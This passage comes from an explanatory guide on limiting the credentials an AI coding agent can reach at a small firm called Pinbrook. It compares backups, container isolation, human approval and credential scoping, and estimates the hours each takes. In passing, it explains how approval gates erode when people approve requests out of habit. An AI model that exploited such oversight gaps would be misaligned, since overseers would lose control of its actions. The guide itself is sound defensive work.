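Pinbrook also breaks the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because its deployment profile gives its agent the SSH key to the production server. The lead developer already watches each release, so typing the release command herself would take her little extra time, and the agent would then never need a high-rated credential. A small team should follow this advice, since it has the least capacity to recover from a bad release.

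Official advice for small businesses is shorter but mostly covers other risks. *Artificial intelligence for small business*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with New Zealand's cyber agency and an Australian small-business council, has a nine-item checklist that deals mainly with the data staff share with online AI tools. No item covers the passwords and tokens that an agent can reach. The one-page sheet on AI-enabled attacks doesn't discuss them either, although it advises owners to name a person or service provider responsible for their websites' security.

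*Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), the Cyber Readiness Institute's guide to AI agents for small and medium-sized businesses, presents agents as a way to automate complex work without hiring more people. That appeals most to companies that are short of staff, which also have the fewest people to supervise an agent.

### How many hours it takes

These are assumptions for Pinbrook, with one agent and 12 credentials. Nobody has measured how long the method takes real teams.

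| First pass | Hours |
|---|---|
| List the credentials | 4 |
| Rate the damage each could do | 3 |
| Choose the task profiles | 2 |
| Remove, narrow and replace access | 10 |
| Check the result and set up decoys and limits | 3 |
| **Total** | **22** |

The method takes about three working days of effort but at least a month to finish, because the lead developer can't revoke an old key until she has waited for any monthly job that might still use it.

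Upkeep takes less time in one sitting than the initial work, but it continues every year. Pinbrook's scheduled checks take 14 hours a year. If one person leaves, the team adds four tool servers and four models, and someone pastes a key in the wrong place six times, the extra reviews add about five hours. If one task in ten stops because the agent lacks a permission, dealing with those stops takes roughly another 17 hours. Upkeep therefore takes about 36 hours a year, and the 22 hours of initial work bring the first year to about 58.

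Five people working 1,700 hours a year each work 8,500 hours in total, so 58 hours is about 0.7% of the company's time. But one person does most of the work, usually in the weeks when she is trying to release something. If 21% of the agent's tasks stop, as in Noyan's test, handling the stops takes about 36 hours instead of 17, which raises the first-year total from 58 hours to about 77. A team that can't keep this up should use only the parts of the method it can keep doing.

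### If the team has only one afternoon

Scoping competes with separate backups, an isolated environment for the agent, and human approval of risky actions. Each protects against something the others do not.

Backups work whatever caused the loss, and they don't require a team to find every credential first. A team can restore its data after an agent misuses a credential it needed, an attacker exploits a software flaw, or a colleague types the wrong command. A backup with another provider would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble. The six agencies likewise end their guidance by telling organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

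Backups are also fairly cheap. Supabase's Free plan has no automatic backups, but its Pro plan makes one daily and keeps it for seven days. For another $100 a month, a customer can restore the database to a chosen moment in the past week instead of to the previous night. The team still needs a copy elsewhere in case someone deletes the whole account.

On the other hand, a backup can't undo a theft of data or refund a bill, and it would have done nothing for METR.

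An isolated environment, such as a container, is the quickest way to protect credentials that the team doesn't know about. It doesn't protect the credentials that the agent keeps, and a separate machine is no safer if outsiders can get into it, as they did at METR.

Human approval takes almost no preparation and can stop a harmful action even when the agent has a legitimate credential for it. The agencies advise that people decide in advance which actions need approval, rather than leave that to the agent. But if requests are frequent, people soon approve them out of habit, and approval does nothing to stop a thief who has copied a key and can use it without the agent.

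Scoping is the only option that limits what someone can do with a stolen key, and it keeps working when nobody is paying attention. It is also the slowest option, and any credential the team overlooks stays as dangerous as before.

A company whose live data exists in only one place should start with backups, because losing that data could close the business and no other measure can restore the data. A company that holds medical records might reasonably start with isolation, since disclosure could hurt its customers more than a lost day of work would. Before either step, the team should take a few minutes to set spending limits.

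Pinbrook already copies its database to AWS every night, but suppose nobody has ever restored a copy or listed the credentials. The afternoon might go as follows. Each step is followed by the damage total that the full list would show at that point.

| Minutes | What the lead developer does | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Restores last night's backup to a spare database and compares the bookings | 30 |
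| 60 | Moves the agent into a container with only the main project folder | 16 |
| 30 | Looks through the AWS and hosting pages, and revokes keys that nobody has used for months | 13 |
| 60 | Clears the list of commands that the agent may run without asking, and replaces the production database login she finds there | 10 |

The restore test does not lower the total, although it may be the most useful part of the afternoon. The total measures only what the agent can reach, so a team cannot use it to choose between scoping and backups.

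The container removes 14 points because it cuts the agent off from the SSH key, the AWS administrator key, the hosting token, the live payment key and the Slack token. It also makes the backup safer, since the agent could previously have used the administrator key to delete every copy. The lead developer can revoke the old AWS key without finding it first, because AWS lists it as active and unused.

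Six of the remaining 10 points come from her broad GitHub login and the publishing token that the agent could get through it. To replace that login, she would need a second afternoon to create an account for the agent, narrow its token and protect the build secrets.
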